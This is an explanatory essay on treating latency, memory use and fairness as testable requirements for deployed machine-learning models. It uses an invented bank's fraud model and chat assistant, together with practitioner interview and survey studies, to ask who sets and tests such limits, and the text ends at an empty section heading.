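# Latency, memory use and fairness as requirements for deployed models, and who is responsible for testing them

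## Models, products and the teams that build them

Latency, memory use and fairness are qualities of a machine-learning model that its accuracy does not capture. Latency is the time between a request and the answer. Memory use is how much memory the model occupies while it runs. Fairness, in the narrow sense that engineers can measure, means that the model's mistakes do not fall more heavily on one group of people than on another. These qualities start to matter when an organisation puts a model into a product, because customers then wait for its answers and are affected by its errors, and somebody has to pay for the machines. Researchers have long judged models mainly by accuracy, and companies have picked up the habit, often without making clear who should test the other qualities.

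### How a model learns and how people score it

A machine-learning model learns its rules from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. To build a model that recognises card fraud, data scientists collect past payments, label each as fraudulent or legitimate, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the outputs match the labels reasonably well. Fraud models that do the same job, taking in a payment and producing a risk score, can differ greatly in size. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's model made of 250 small decision trees. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 6.9 billion parameters, which the payments company Ant International runs on live card payments.

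Judging such a model is harder than judging ordinary software. A tester can check a tax program against the tax code, but nobody can write equivalent rules for turning speech into text or spotting fraud, which is why people use machine learning for these jobs. In *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building products with models, Kästner (2025) concludes that we can ask only whether such a component works well enough, on average, on some test data or in a particular system, and no longer whether it is correct.

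Those test data have to be examples the model has not seen, because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to one trick, which is to split the data in two, do anything at all with the training part, and rank the models on the test part. Careful teams set aside a third part, the validation data, for choosing among candidate versions, since picking the best of many versions on one dataset also fits the choice to that dataset's quirks. The held-out test data stay untouched until the end. A shared test set that many people compete on is a benchmark, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls such benchmarks the dominant method for evaluating machine-learning models.

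In its simplest form, accuracy is a fraction:

accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

*Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a cancer-screening model that sorts patients into three grades. The model grades 116 of 164 patients correctly, an accuracy of 0.707.

The fraction of correct outputs is misleading when the thing to be found is rare. In the bank system that Mestre and colleagues describe, about 0.08% of payments are fraudulent, so a model that approved every payment would be right 99.92% of the time and catch no fraud. Data scientists therefore also measure recall, the share of actual frauds that the model flags, and precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. Mestre and colleagues give a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.71 on about 4.2 million payments a day. At those rates, the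 model would catch roughly 2,800 frauds a day, miss 570 and wrongly flag some 1,100 honest payments. They present the system as a representative case for comparing ways to explain a model's decisions, so the figures are better read as plausible values than as an audit of a particular bank. Accuracy in the broad sense means any measure of how often a model's outputs are right, including all of these.

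Accuracy, however finely measured, does not reflect a model's speed or memory use. To compute it, a data scientist runs the model on every stored example, compares each output with its label, and divides the number of matches by the number of examples. A model that answers in twenty milliseconds and one that answers in twenty seconds get the same score if they give the same answers. The score also does not depend on whether the model fits on a phone or fills several servers.

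Accuracy can also hide differences between groups, because it is an average. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 customers, 9,000 from one group and 1,000 from another. A model that gets 2% of each group wrong makes 180 mistakes in the larger group and 20 in the smaller. A model that gets 1% of the larger group and 11% of the smaller group wrong makes 90 and 110. Both make 200 mistakes and score 98%, but the second is eleven times as likely to be wrong about a member of the smaller group as about a member of the larger one. The Carnegie Mellon slides list this kind of averaging among the common pitfalls of evaluation. To see the difference, someone must know which group each example belongs to and calculate each group's error rate separately.

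Kästner opens his book with a fictional start-up that runs into these problems. Its founder has a speech-recognition model that beat its rivals by a wide margin on academic test data. But customers' recordings are noisier than the benchmark's, and customers lose patience if a transcript takes more than fifteen minutes. Live captioning is unrealistic without expensive hardware at the venue. A conference organiser publicly complains that the transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular are barely intelligible. The original accuracy figures were correct, but they did not measure what the customers needed.

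### The system around the model

Customers buy a whole piece of software that contains a model. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) call such software an ML-enabled system if at least one of its functions depends on a machine-learning component. The component includes both the trained model and the pipeline that turns raw data into the model's inputs. In *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of his book, Kästner notes that the model's share of the whole varies a good deal. The model is the core of a transcription service but a small extra in tax software that also predicts a customer's risk of an audit.

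In Ant International's system, every card payment triggers one scoring request. One piece of software assembles the inputs, including the recent history of the user, the card and the device. Fetching that history typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The model then computes a score, which takes about 47 milliseconds on average and has a limit of 120. Another piece of software combines the score with the company's current rules and decides what to do with the payment. The whole sequence must finish within 250 milliseconds. The history lookup usually takes longer than the model, and a faster model would not help a payment delayed by the lookup.

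The same paper shows that a gain in the model's accuracy is different from a gain for the business. From June to August 2026, Han and colleagues had the new model and an older one score live payments without acting on the scores. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked as riskiest included 29.8% of the risky transactions, compared with 7.4% for the older model. From August to October, each model made real decisions on its own share of the traffic, and the new model's chargeback rate (the value of payments reversed after a dispute, as a share of the value of successful payments) was about 28% lower. That is a large saving, but its size could not have been predicted from the fourfold gain in recall. Kästner cites experiments at the travel site Booking.com in which more accurate models of customers' preferences did not reliably increase bookings and sometimes reduced them.

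*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 50 interview and survey studies covering more than 4,700 practitioners. One difficulty that came up across the studies was moving from a focus on the model to a view of the whole system.

### Model teams, product teams and operations staff

Part of the difficulty is that different people build different parts. In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar and Lewis (2021) report interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies, and sort the teams by responsibility. The model team, mostly data scientists, builds, trains and evaluates the model. The product team builds the software around the model and is responsible to users or clients for the result. The operations staff install new versions, watch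 the servers and deal with outages.

The model team's job differed considerably across the 28 organisations. In 18, the model team also deployed the model and gave the product team an interface for calling it. In four, the model team handed over its code or model files and left the rest to the product team. In five, a single team or even a single person did everything, and one start-up had a separate team for deployment. Because the sample is small, these proportions are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

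These groups also learn to value different things. Kästner writes that data scientists tend to judge their work by accuracy on held-out data, may begin to look into fairness, and rarely focus on latency, while software engineers are used to balancing many qualities against a budget and a deadline. He admits that this contrast is oversimplified, but employers can reinforce it. In his chapter *Interdisciplinary Teams*, he notes that performance reviews may judge engineers by the features they ship, operators by downtime, and data scientists by gains in accuracy. Google's published guide to roles on machine-learning projects lists an ML engineer's deliverable as a deployed model with "sufficient prediction quality to meet business goals". Those goals could include speed, memory use and fairness, but prediction quality is the only one of these qualities mentioned in the phrase.

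Now that companies build products on large language models, the team that trains the model often works at a different firm. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom use a supplier's models through an API instead of training their own. The paper separates model-level evaluation, which tests a language model's abilities with benchmarks, from product-level evaluation, which tests the complete product in the setting where people use it. The supplier's benchmark scores cover model-level evaluation, but the firm that built the product is responsible for product-level evaluation, and its staff may never have trained a model.

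### Two invented examples

Two examples make these distinctions easier to follow. Both are invented, and both belong to the same imaginary bank.

The first is a bank's fraud model. When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal sends the bank a request for approval. The bank's software sends the payment details to the model, which returns a score, and the bank refuses the payment if the score is above a set threshold. The bank's data scientists built the model, a payments team built the approval software around it, and operations staff run both day and night. If the model is slow, the bank must either keep the shopper waiting or approve the payment unscored. If it is too large for its servers, the bank must buy bigger ones or run fewer copies, which makes payments queue at busy hours. If it wrongly flags honest payments more often for some customers, such as recent immigrants who regularly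 pay for things abroad, those customers have their cards refused more often.

The bank's model has to answer quickly because it runs while the customer is waiting to pay. In the card-fraud example in Kästner's chapter *Quality Attributes of ML Components*, a company analyses payments for banks and has staff to review them by hand, and there an answer within a few seconds is good enough.

The second example is the bank's customer-service assistant, a chat window where customers ask about fees, lost cards or payments they do not recognise. It uses a language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and writes its reply a piece at a time. The bank bought the model from a supplier, but its own staff wrote the model's instructions, connected it to the bank's help pages and designed the chat window. The bank therefore has a product team for the assistant, while the people who trained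 the model work elsewhere. If the assistant is slow, customers give up and telephone the call centre, which it was supposed to relieve. Each open conversation takes up memory, so the more memory the model needs per conversation, the fewer customers it can serve at once on the same machine. If the supplier runs the machines, this limit leads to a higher price or a longer wait for the bank. If the assistant works less well for customers who write in a second language, they get wrong answers about their money, or no help with questions that it answers for others.

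### Two meanings of "performance"

People discussing either example could easily misunderstand each other, because "performance" has two meanings. Data scientists usually mean a model's accuracy, while many software engineers mean response time. Nahar and Lewis heard of this confusion in their interviews, more often between teams but also within a single team. Usage varies in published papers too. Lewis and colleagues give accuracy as their example of "model performance". Han and colleagues use both senses in one paper, with "risk-prediction performance" for how well the model ranks risky payments and "inference performance" as the heading of a paragraph about response time in milliseconds.

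At the bank, the manager of the payments team might ask for a high-performance fraud model, meaning one that answers within a tenth of a second. The data scientists might take this to mean high recall, spend three months improving it, and deliver a model that takes half a second. The misunderstanding may go unnoticed until somebody connects the model to the approval software. The Carnegie Mellon slides recommend writing "prediction accuracy" or "inference latency" instead of "performance" alone.

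Clearer wording would settle what the payments manager meant, but not whether anyone had written the requirement down or whose job it was to time the model before it went live. The model teams that Nahar and Lewis interviewed usually did not feel responsible for testing latency, memory use or fairness, and the assistant's model team does not work for the bank. What do organisations require of their models besides correct answers, which of those requirements do they test, and who tests them?

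## When a quality becomes a requirement

Suppose the bank's payments manager stops asking for "performance" and tells the data scientists that the fraud check should be fast and fair. They now know which qualities she cares about, but they still can't tell whether a particular model has them. A tenth of a second is fast for searching an archive but slow for one step of a card payment. She also hasn't said which customers to compare when judging fairness, or how large a difference between them is too large.

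### The parts of a quality requirement

The software standard ISO/IEC 25030 (ISO, 2019) defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. A quality requirement is about the properties a product must have to serve the purpose for which people use it. IREB's *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* limits the term "quality requirement" to concerns not covered by functional requirements, which state what a system must do. In the bank's approval software, refusing a payment with a high score is a function, and the speed of the refusal is a quality.

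Speed is a quality, and "the check should be fast" is a wish about it. A metric measures the quality, for example as the time within which the check answers 99% of requests. If the data scientists measure 75 milliseconds, they cannot judge from that number alone whether the check is fast enough. They have a quality requirement once somebody sets a limit on the metric and states when the limit applies, because the model can then fail to meet it.

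Bass, Clements and Kazman, who criticize untestable definitions in their slides on quality attributes, recommend writing each requirement as a scenario with six parts. At the bank, a shop's terminal (the source) sends a payment (the stimulus) to the fraud check (the artifact) during the busiest hour (the environment). The check returns a score (the response) within 60 milliseconds in 99 cases out of 100 (the response measure). This is a good template, but it has no part for the person who decides what happens when the check is too slow, and without such a person nobody has to act on a missed limit.

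A checkable requirement therefore needs a measure, a threshold, the conditions of the test, and someone who decides on a failure. The manager's sentence might become these two statements, with invented figures:

- While the bank receives 200 payments a second, the fraud check, running on the bank's production servers, returns a score within 60 milliseconds for at least 99% of payments. If a new version misses this limit, the head of payments decides whether to release it.
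- Over three months of honest payments, the fraud check wrongly refuses those of recent immigrants at most 1.5 times as often as those of other customers. A recent immigrant is anyone who moved to the country in the past five years. If a new version exceeds the limit, the head of compliance decides whether to release it.

Most of the wording in these requirements specifies conditions, and leaving any of them out could let a bad model pass. A model that answers in 20 milliseconds on an idle server may take 200 milliseconds when requests queue. A data scientist's workstation may have a faster chip than the production servers. The ratio of 1.5 means little until the bank defines "recent immigrant".

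The conditions should also include the amount of test data. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) criticises an earlier method for testing only whether a model's success rate reaches a preset threshold, which gives no measure of confidence in the result. The bank would have the same problem with its fairness limit. Say the bank's payment check wrongly refuses 0.4% of other customers' honest payments, so the limit for recent immigrants is 0.6%. If the test data hold 2,500 honest payments by recent immigrants, the check may refuse 15 of them. A model with a true refusal rate of 0.8% for this group, twice the rate for other customers, would refuse 20 on average, but by luck it would refuse 15 or fewer about one time in six. With 25,000 payments, its chance of passing would be well under one in a thousand.

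### Working out the model's share

The figure of 60 milliseconds has to come from somewhere, and the shopper at the till has no opinion on it. What matters to her is how long the whole approval takes. Suppose the bank has promised shops an answer within 150 milliseconds. Carrying the messages over the network and running the other checks, such as whether the account holds enough money, takes 90 milliseconds. The rest is left for the fraud model:

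model's limit = product's limit − time for everything else = 150 − 90 = 60 milliseconds

The 60-millisecond limit is a derived requirement, which means that someone worked out what the model must do from what the product must do. The subtraction is exact for a single payment but only a first approximation when 99% of payments must meet the limit, because payments that are slow at one step may not be slow at the next.

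The bank also has to state whether the 60 milliseconds include preparing the model's inputs, which Lewis and colleagues count as part of the component. If they do, and looking up a customer's history takes 50 milliseconds, about as long as at Ant International, the model has 10 milliseconds left. Data scientists who thought they had 60 could build a model that takes six times as long as allowed.

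Memory limits come about in the same way. Suppose a server has 24 gigabytes of memory and its other software needs four. If the bank wants four copies of the model on each server for busy hours, each copy can use at most five gigabytes at its peak.

A slow model can also lead the bank to revise the product's requirements. If the most accurate model takes 80 milliseconds, the bank can choose a less accurate one, shorten the other checks from 90 milliseconds to 70, or promise shops 170 milliseconds instead of 150. The data scientists control only the choice of model. Lewis and colleagues therefore want the results of model tests to go back to the people who design the system, especially when the demands on the model turn out to be unrealistic. They add that a model trained elsewhere also has derived requirements. The bank cannot change how a supplier trains the model for its customer-service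 assistant, but it can use these requirements to choose among suppliers.

ISO/IEC 25030 uses "deployment" to mean passing requirements down from a system to its parts, which is confusing because software teams use the word for putting a program into service. The standard uses "derivation" for translating one type of requirement into another at the same level, for example an outcome that users need into a property of the product.

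### The standard lists of qualities

Teams can start from a quality model, which is a list of defined qualities, not a machine learning model. The best-known one for software is ISO/IEC 25010, now in its second edition (ISO, 2023). It has nine headings: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Performance efficiency includes latency, as "time behaviour", and memory use, as "resource utilization".

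The definitions under these headings don't set specific limits. A product has good time behaviour if its response times and throughput "meet the requirements", and good resource utilisation if it uses no more than "the specified amount". The bank can use the standard as a reminder to set a limit on response time, but it has to choose the figure of 150 milliseconds itself.

ISO/IEC 25059 extends ISO/IEC 25010 to AI systems. ISO (2023) published the first edition in June 2023 and based it on the 2011 version of 25010, which ISO replaced five months later. The extension adds qualities such as robustness, transparency and intervenability. The last of these means that an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European text of the draft second edition, aligns the list of qualities with the newer 25010 and adds environmental sustainability. National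 standards bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026. In mid-2026 ISO still listed it as under development, so the 2023 edition remained current. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date.

The draft's table of product qualities omits fairness. The term appears in a note on "societal and ethical risk mitigation", in a list that also includes privacy, professional responsibility and labour practices. The note belongs to the part on quality in use, which concerns what happens to people when they use the product. It gives no definition or measure that someone could use to test a fraud model for fairness. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* similarly criticises 25059 as a whole for staying at a high level, which means companies must define metrics and thresholds before they can apply it. ISO offers measures for AI systems in a companion document, ISO/IEC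 TS 25058, which it is also revising.

### Separating the model from the system

In February 2026 Lewis and colleagues raised a different objection to 25059, that it mixes properties of the whole system with properties of the model. Their example is co-existence, the ability of a product to share an environment with other products without harming them. The bank's fraud model might run on the same servers as the software that checks account balances. The data scientists have only the model, so they cannot test whether it interferes with the balance software. They can test whether the model uses less than five gigabytes of memory, if somebody has told them that the balance software needs the rest.

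To separate the levels, the team collected 163 quality attributes from three ISO standards, a framework from Booking.com and an academic study of practitioners. Two software engineers and two data scientists wrote each attribute on a card and sorted the cards by similar meaning into 80 groups. They then labeled each group by whether a developer can test the attribute on the model component, whether it belongs to the system but places demands on the component, or whether only the complete system can be tested for it. A group could receive both of the first two labels.

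The team marked 44 groups as testable on the component and 65 as sources of demands from the system. Forty groups, including time behaviour and fairness, received both marks. Four concerned only the component, and ten concerned only the system. (These counts add up to 79, one short of the total.) The team therefore judged that, for nearly every attribute a data scientist can test on a model, the system also helps determine what the model must achieve.

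The sorting required a good deal of judgement. The four raters' agreement before discussion was 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the remaining cases through discussion, so another team might well sort some of them differently. From the 44 testable groups they defined 35 attributes, then removed trustworthiness because it combined several others. After further rounds, and after a fifth member joined, they had 30 attributes in seven categories: behaviour analysis, confidence, consistency, continued operation, maintenance and evolution, responsible AI, and security and privacy.

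An earlier paper, *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020), sorts qualities by whether they concern the model, the data, the system, the infrastructure or the environment. It places the efficiency of running a model under infrastructure, whereas Lewis and colleagues count time behaviour as testable on the component. Both are defensible, because the same model runs faster on a better chip, but a developer can time it on any chip she has. A latency requirement that names the hardware works under either scheme.

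### Scalability, fairness and accuracy

The most extensive academic classification is De Martino and Palomba's 2023 review, *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*. They screened about 81,000 search results, kept 69 papers, and found 30 non-functional requirements, which they grouped into six classes. Their classes differ from those of the standards and of Lewis and colleagues, most of all for three qualities.

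| Quality | ISO/IEC 25059, draft second edition | Lewis and colleagues | De Martino and Palomba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | performance efficiency | continued operation | efficiency |
| Memory use | performance efficiency | continued operation | efficiency (as storage space) |
| Scalability | flexibility | left out | efficiency |
| Fairness | a note under quality in use | responsible AI | sustainability |
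| Accuracy | functional suitability | confidence | a class of its own |

Scalability is the ability to cope with more work by adding resources. Lewis and colleagues unanimously dropped it from their list in an early round because they saw it as a property of the system rather than the model. When they later surveyed 22 practitioners, scalability was among the ten most common answers, both as a property to test and as one missing from the list. Suppose payments double to 400 a second on the last Friday before Christmas and the bank must still answer within 150 milliseconds. The response time depends on spare servers, the software that spreads requests among them, and the database behind them, so only a test of the whole system can show whether the bank meets the requirement. The practitioners were still right to want scalability on the list, because a slow or bulky model makes the extra payments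 more expensive to handle. The data scientists need a requirement derived from the bank's, stating how many payments one copy of the model must score per second and how much memory it may use.

Fairness is more awkward, because a model can meet its own limit while the product breaks the same limit. Suppose the bank's fixed rules, such as a block on payments from certain countries, refuse 0.5% of recent immigrants' honest payments and 0.2% of other customers'. The fraud model refuses a further 0.6% of recent immigrants' honest payments and 0.4% of other customers', a ratio of exactly 1.5, which just meets the limit. If the rules and the model never refuse the same payment, the totals are 1.1% and 0.6%, a ratio of about 1.8. To keep the whole system to 1.5, the bank would have to limit the total for recent immigrants to 0.9%. The rules already account for 0.5%, so the model could add only 0.4%,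 the same rate as for other customers.

This is the same subtraction as for the 60 milliseconds, but the starting figure comes from a different source. The bank can measure how long shops and shoppers will wait, but no measurement can show that 1.5 is the right amount of inequality. Someone with the authority to choose that figure has to do so and defend it.

Accuracy could be considered a quality of a model or simply its job. De Martino and Palomba count it as non-functional, partly because earlier papers did and partly because it fits the usual definition of the term, a criterion for judging how a system operates rather than what it does. ISO classes accuracy as "functional correctness" under functional suitability, which is one of its nine quality headings. Lewis and colleagues define a quality attribute as going beyond the component's basic function, but include functional correctness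 among their 30 attributes.

Whether accuracy is called a functional or a non-functional requirement makes little difference to testing, because it needs a measure, a threshold, conditions and a decision-maker either way. The label matters more when people count which requirements are studied or tested. Accuracy appears in 53 of the 69 papers De Martino and Palomba reviewed, and fairness in 19. If accuracy counts as non-functional, a team that has tested only accuracy could truthfully report that it tests non-functional requirements.

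### Can anyone specify a learned model in advance?

One could accept these definitions and still doubt that they apply to machine learning, where nobody can write down the right output for every input. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, a paper on automated driving, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) list the lack of a requirements specification among the basic weaknesses of learned models. Because the training and test data usually come from the same pool, developers have to assume that road conditions will resemble those data.

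Kuwajima and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which is to treat the test data as the specification and agree on their make-up before anyone trains a model. In their example, 40% of the test images show fine weather by day, 30% fine weather at night, 20% rain by day and 10% rain at night, and each condition has its own required recognition rates. By day in fine weather the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians, because there are many about, and 80% of vehicles. At night it must recognise 85% of each. The bank could do the same with payments in shops, online and abroad. The remedy does not specify the right answer for any single image or payment, and it goes out of date as conditions change, which in fraud happens whenever criminals find a new method. But it gives the developers definite targets to test the model against.

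The objection is much weaker for latency and memory. The bank can time how long the model takes to score a payment without knowing whether the payment was fraudulent. It could have set its limits of 60 milliseconds and five gigabytes before its data scientists collected any examples. The practitioners Lewis and colleagues surveyed rated time behaviour and resource utilisation among the easiest attributes to test. Fairness is an intermediate case, because the bank can choose the ratio of 1.5 in advance, but checking it requires finding out which of the refused payments were honest.

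Even a time limit needs care when the amount of work varies. The bank's assistant writes its replies piece by piece, so long answers take longer, and a limit of three seconds for every reply would penalise a thorough explanation of a disputed payment. The bank would do better to set a maximum wait for the first words and a minimum pace after that, for questions up to a stated length and with a stated number of conversations open at once.

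## What model teams are asked to deliver

Real model teams seem to rarely receive testable limits like the ones the payments manager at the imaginary bank can now give her data scientists. The evidence comes from interviews, volunteer surveys and one case study that reconstructed 15 months of a project. Researchers cannot sample at random because no complete list exists of companies that build ML-enabled systems, so they found participants through personal contacts, partner companies and social media. A few dozen interviews can show in detail how a requirement gets lost between two teams, but they cannot establish what share of companies have the problem.

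### Starting with the model or with the product

Nahar and Lewis prepared for their 45 interviews by collecting the collaboration problems described in 15 earlier papers. They spoke with each participant for 30 to 60 minutes, drew diagrams of who was responsible for what in each organisation, and marked where the problems arose. They then compared their results with the literature and sent a draft to the participants. Ten replied, and all broadly agreed with it. Of the 45 participants, 23 worked mainly on machine learning, nine were software engineers and five were managers. The researchers interviewed no clients, and in several organisations they reached only one person, so their account of requirements comes mostly from the people who receive them.

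Thirteen of the 28 organisations built a model first and a product around it later. There, the model team may get only some data and an instruction to predict something accurately. One participant said there "isn't always an actual spec" of the data or of what the model should do. Another thirteen started from a product, often an existing one, and added a model to it. The bank's fraud check would belong in this group, because the approval software and the promise to shops came before the model. In the remaining two, the model and product teams worked in parallel.

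Starting from the product should make it easier to set limits for the model, because someone can work them out by subtraction, as the bank did. Nahar and Lewis write that the model's requirements on this path often include constraints such as latency and memory, but the individual reports they list give little support for "often". They also found that organisations on this path often failed to turn product requirements into clear requirements for the model.

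### What the 45 practitioners reported

Most of the requirements that reached model teams concerned accuracy. Demands for data security and privacy were also common, usually because the data's owner or the law imposed them, and Nahar and Lewis cite 15 participants on this point. Three participants reported a latency requirement, one each at a product-first organisation, a model-first organisation and an organisation where the teams worked in parallel. One participant, at a model-first organisation, reported a limit on memory use. Two participants, both at model-first organisations, said their model teams had received fairness requirements. There are too few cases to show whether product-first or model-first development is better, but there is no sign in them that starting from the product leads to more such requirements.

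Nine participants said fairness was not yet a concern for them. One worked in operations for a scam-detection product at a large technology company, a situation close to the bank's. Another was an engineer on software that reads prescriptions from photographs.

The low count for fairness is more informative than the low count for latency, because the interviewers' guide includes a question on whether participants consider requirements such as explainability or fairness but has none on latency or memory use. Three participants reported latency requirements, and others may have had them without mentioning them. Two of the 45 participants reported a fairness requirement, and nine said fairness was not a concern. Nahar and Lewis do not say how the other 34 answered, so some of them may also have had fairness requirements.

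Two participants said that ignoring qualities such as latency or scalability had later caused problems when their organisations integrated or operated the model.

### The participant with all three requirements

Nahar and Lewis argue that because model teams lack requirements beyond accuracy, they usually do not feel responsible for testing latency, memory use or fairness. They cite nine participants in support, each identified by a code in which the number stands for the organisation and the letter for the person.

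One of the nine, P14a, worked on a transcription service at a mid-sized technology company and was the only participant who reported all three requirements, for latency, memory use and fairness. P14a's case suggests that missing requirements are not the whole reason the nine did not feel responsible.

The sixth organisation, a start-up, is a second awkward case because its co-founder, P6a, reported a latency requirement, while its AI scientist, P6b, is among the nine. Perhaps the co-founder never passed the requirement on, or the AI scientist left the timing to whoever deployed the model, since the model team there handed over its code for others to run. So two of the three organisations in which someone reported a latency requirement have a member among the nine.

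These citations are weak evidence. A participant code after a sentence means only that the researchers thought something in that interview supported it. The sentence here covers three qualities and a reason, and P14a may have felt responsible for timing the model but not for checking its fairness. The citation probably isn't a mistake, because Nahar and Lewis also cite P14a among five participants who saw their job as finished once they had delivered a model evaluated for accuracy. The explanation is plausible, but it is one person's view, and too few teams in the study had such requirements to compare teams with and without them. P14a's case suggests that a team can receive a limit and still assume that testing it is somebody else's job.

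### A survey of 188 practitioners

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) is based on a survey that received 188 complete answers from 25 countries between January and April 2022. The researchers sent the link to partner companies and posted it on social media. Most answers came from the researchers' own countries, which include Brazil, Turkey and Germany.

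About 56% of respondents said that project leads handled the requirements for such systems in their organisation, and 55% named data scientists (they could choose several roles). Only 11% named requirements engineers, who specialise in this work. Data scientists therefore often help to set the requirements that they are supposed to meet. About 37% of respondents recorded requirements in notebooks, the most common choice. Notebooks are documents in which data scientists mix code, results and comments while they experiment. About 17% said that nobody documented requirements at all. If the bank's data scientists noted the 60-millisecond limit only in a notebook, the payments team might never see it.

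Alves and colleagues also asked which non-functional requirements typically play a major role in respondents' projects. Data quality was the most common answer, at 70%, followed by model reliability at 43% and system performance at 41%. About 11% said that their projects did not consider non-functional requirements.

The 41% does not necessarily conflict with the three latency requirements among 45 interviewees, because the questions were different. A respondent who ticks "system performance" on a list says that it matters to the project, but the model team may still have no figure for it. Some of the data scientists who answered may also have taken "performance" to mean accuracy, although Alves and colleagues treat it as a quality of the whole system. Their description of the answers gives no percentage for fairness, so their findings neither support nor contradict the interviews on that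 point.

The margins of error that Alves and colleagues report are much too narrow. For system performance, they give a 95% confidence interval of 40.6% to 41.0%, based on 169 answers. They used bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 new samples at random from the answers already collected and calculating the percentage in each. Their interval is about as wide as one would get for the precision of the average over those 1,000 samples. That interval would shrink further with 10,000 samples, even if no one else answered the survey.

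A reader needs to know instead how much the percentage might change if another 169 people answered. For a random sample, the usual approximation is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 169) ≈ 0.07

The interval should therefore run from roughly 34% to 48%. By the same formula, the 17% without documentation has a margin of about 6 points, and the 11% without non-functional requirements has a margin of about 5. Even these wider margins account only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that people who answer a 20-minute questionnaire about requirements differ from those who ignore it.

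### How practitioners define and measure such requirements

A team that considers a quality important must decide whether the requirement applies to the model or to the product. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, asked ten practitioners about this in interviews between December 2020 and February 2021. Eight said they define such requirements for the model, four for the whole system and two for the data, with some giving more than one answer. In a follow-up survey with 30 usable responses, 21 of the 29 people who answered this question chose the whole system and five chose the model. The two results are hard to compare because the survey allowed only one answer per person, and 20 of the 30 respondents were academics or worked partly in academia.

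A team can define a requirement for the whole system and measure it on the model, or the reverse. Six of the ten interviewees measured qualities on the model, and four measured them on the whole system. At the bank, a test of the fraud model alone would miss a slow account check.

All ten interviewees said they measured these qualities or needed to. Their examples were most specific for accuracy, for which they had standard formulas. One assessed usability by interviewing users. Habibullah and colleagues conclude that practitioners find some qualities, including fairness and explainability, hard to measure because they are not easily quantified. When the researchers asked how teams record their measurements, several interviewees struggled to answer. One mentioned checklists. A safety expert in the vehicle industry described a tool for tracing requirements, with tests to prove that the product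 meets each safety requirement. A manager thought his team should write software to do the measuring but said they had not done so.

In the survey, 19 of 25 respondents agreed that a lack of baselines to compare measurements against makes these qualities hard to measure. Twenty of 26 said that customers' lack of awareness of them was a challenge, and 16 of 26 said the same of engineers. Nobody is likely to set a limit for a quality that neither the customer nor the engineer thinks of.

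The respondents also rated 25 qualities from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). People from industry gave accuracy and reliability an average of 4.67. They gave fairness 3.11, the lowest of all 25, while respondents who worked in both industry and academia gave it 4.38. The industry averages appear to come from only nine people. If one of them had rated fairness one point higher, it would have tied with transparency, so its last place means little, but its distance from accuracy is harder to dismiss. The list did not include response time or memory use. The nearest item was efficiency, which the researchers defined as accomplishing something "with minimal time and effort" and which people from industry rated 3.78.

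### What teams mean by a fairness requirement

The more recent *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) looks more closely at fairness, through interviews with 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. The invitations asked for experience with AI projects and did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. This makes the sample more useful than one drawn from fairness specialists, although the participants were still volunteers, mostly from an open call on LinkedIn.

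Ten of the 26 participants reported that their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements. One said that all communication about them took place in internal meetings. Eleven used shared platforms, such as the task tracker Jira or Google Drive. Written requirements are not always checkable. One participant gave the example that a model "shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". This requirement compares types of road rather than groups of people, and it specifies no measure of consistency and no threshold.

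Ten participants said they started from problems they saw in the data, such as too few examples of some group. Only two said they worked out with stakeholders or experts what fairness should mean. A team that starts from the data may end up requiring balanced training data rather than limiting how the model treats people. The bank could train its fraud model on equal numbers of payments by recent immigrants and other customers and still refuse one group's honest payments more often.

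Some participants did not separate fairness from accuracy at all. When the interviewers asked one AI researcher for an example of a fairness concern, he answered that a model for a Covid-19 dataset is fair if its accuracy is greater than 80%. A model could meet that condition with all its errors falling on one group. The researcher said this before the interviewers gave him their definition of fairness, and his later answers were better informed, so the remark shows what he understood by the word and not necessarily what he would accept in a product. But he was not alone in relying on general measures. Boufaied and colleagues count eleven participants who used measures such as accuracy as a substitute for fairness measures, twelve with little or no evaluation of fairness, and three who used measures designed for it. (Participants could fall into more than one category.)

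Two participants linked fairness's low priority to the lack of a requirement, as Nahar and Lewis do. A software developer said that his team had no fairness requirement, so there was nothing to trade off against other goals. A data science manager said that fairness would lose priority unless somebody explicitly framed it as a product requirement. The manager's company kept a dedicated document for fairness and ethics requirements, yet Boufaied and colleagues cite the manager as one of the 16 participants who left fairness out when it competed with goals such as deadlines. Like P14a, the manager had written requirements that did not determine what the team did.

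### A project whose requirements were mostly unwritten

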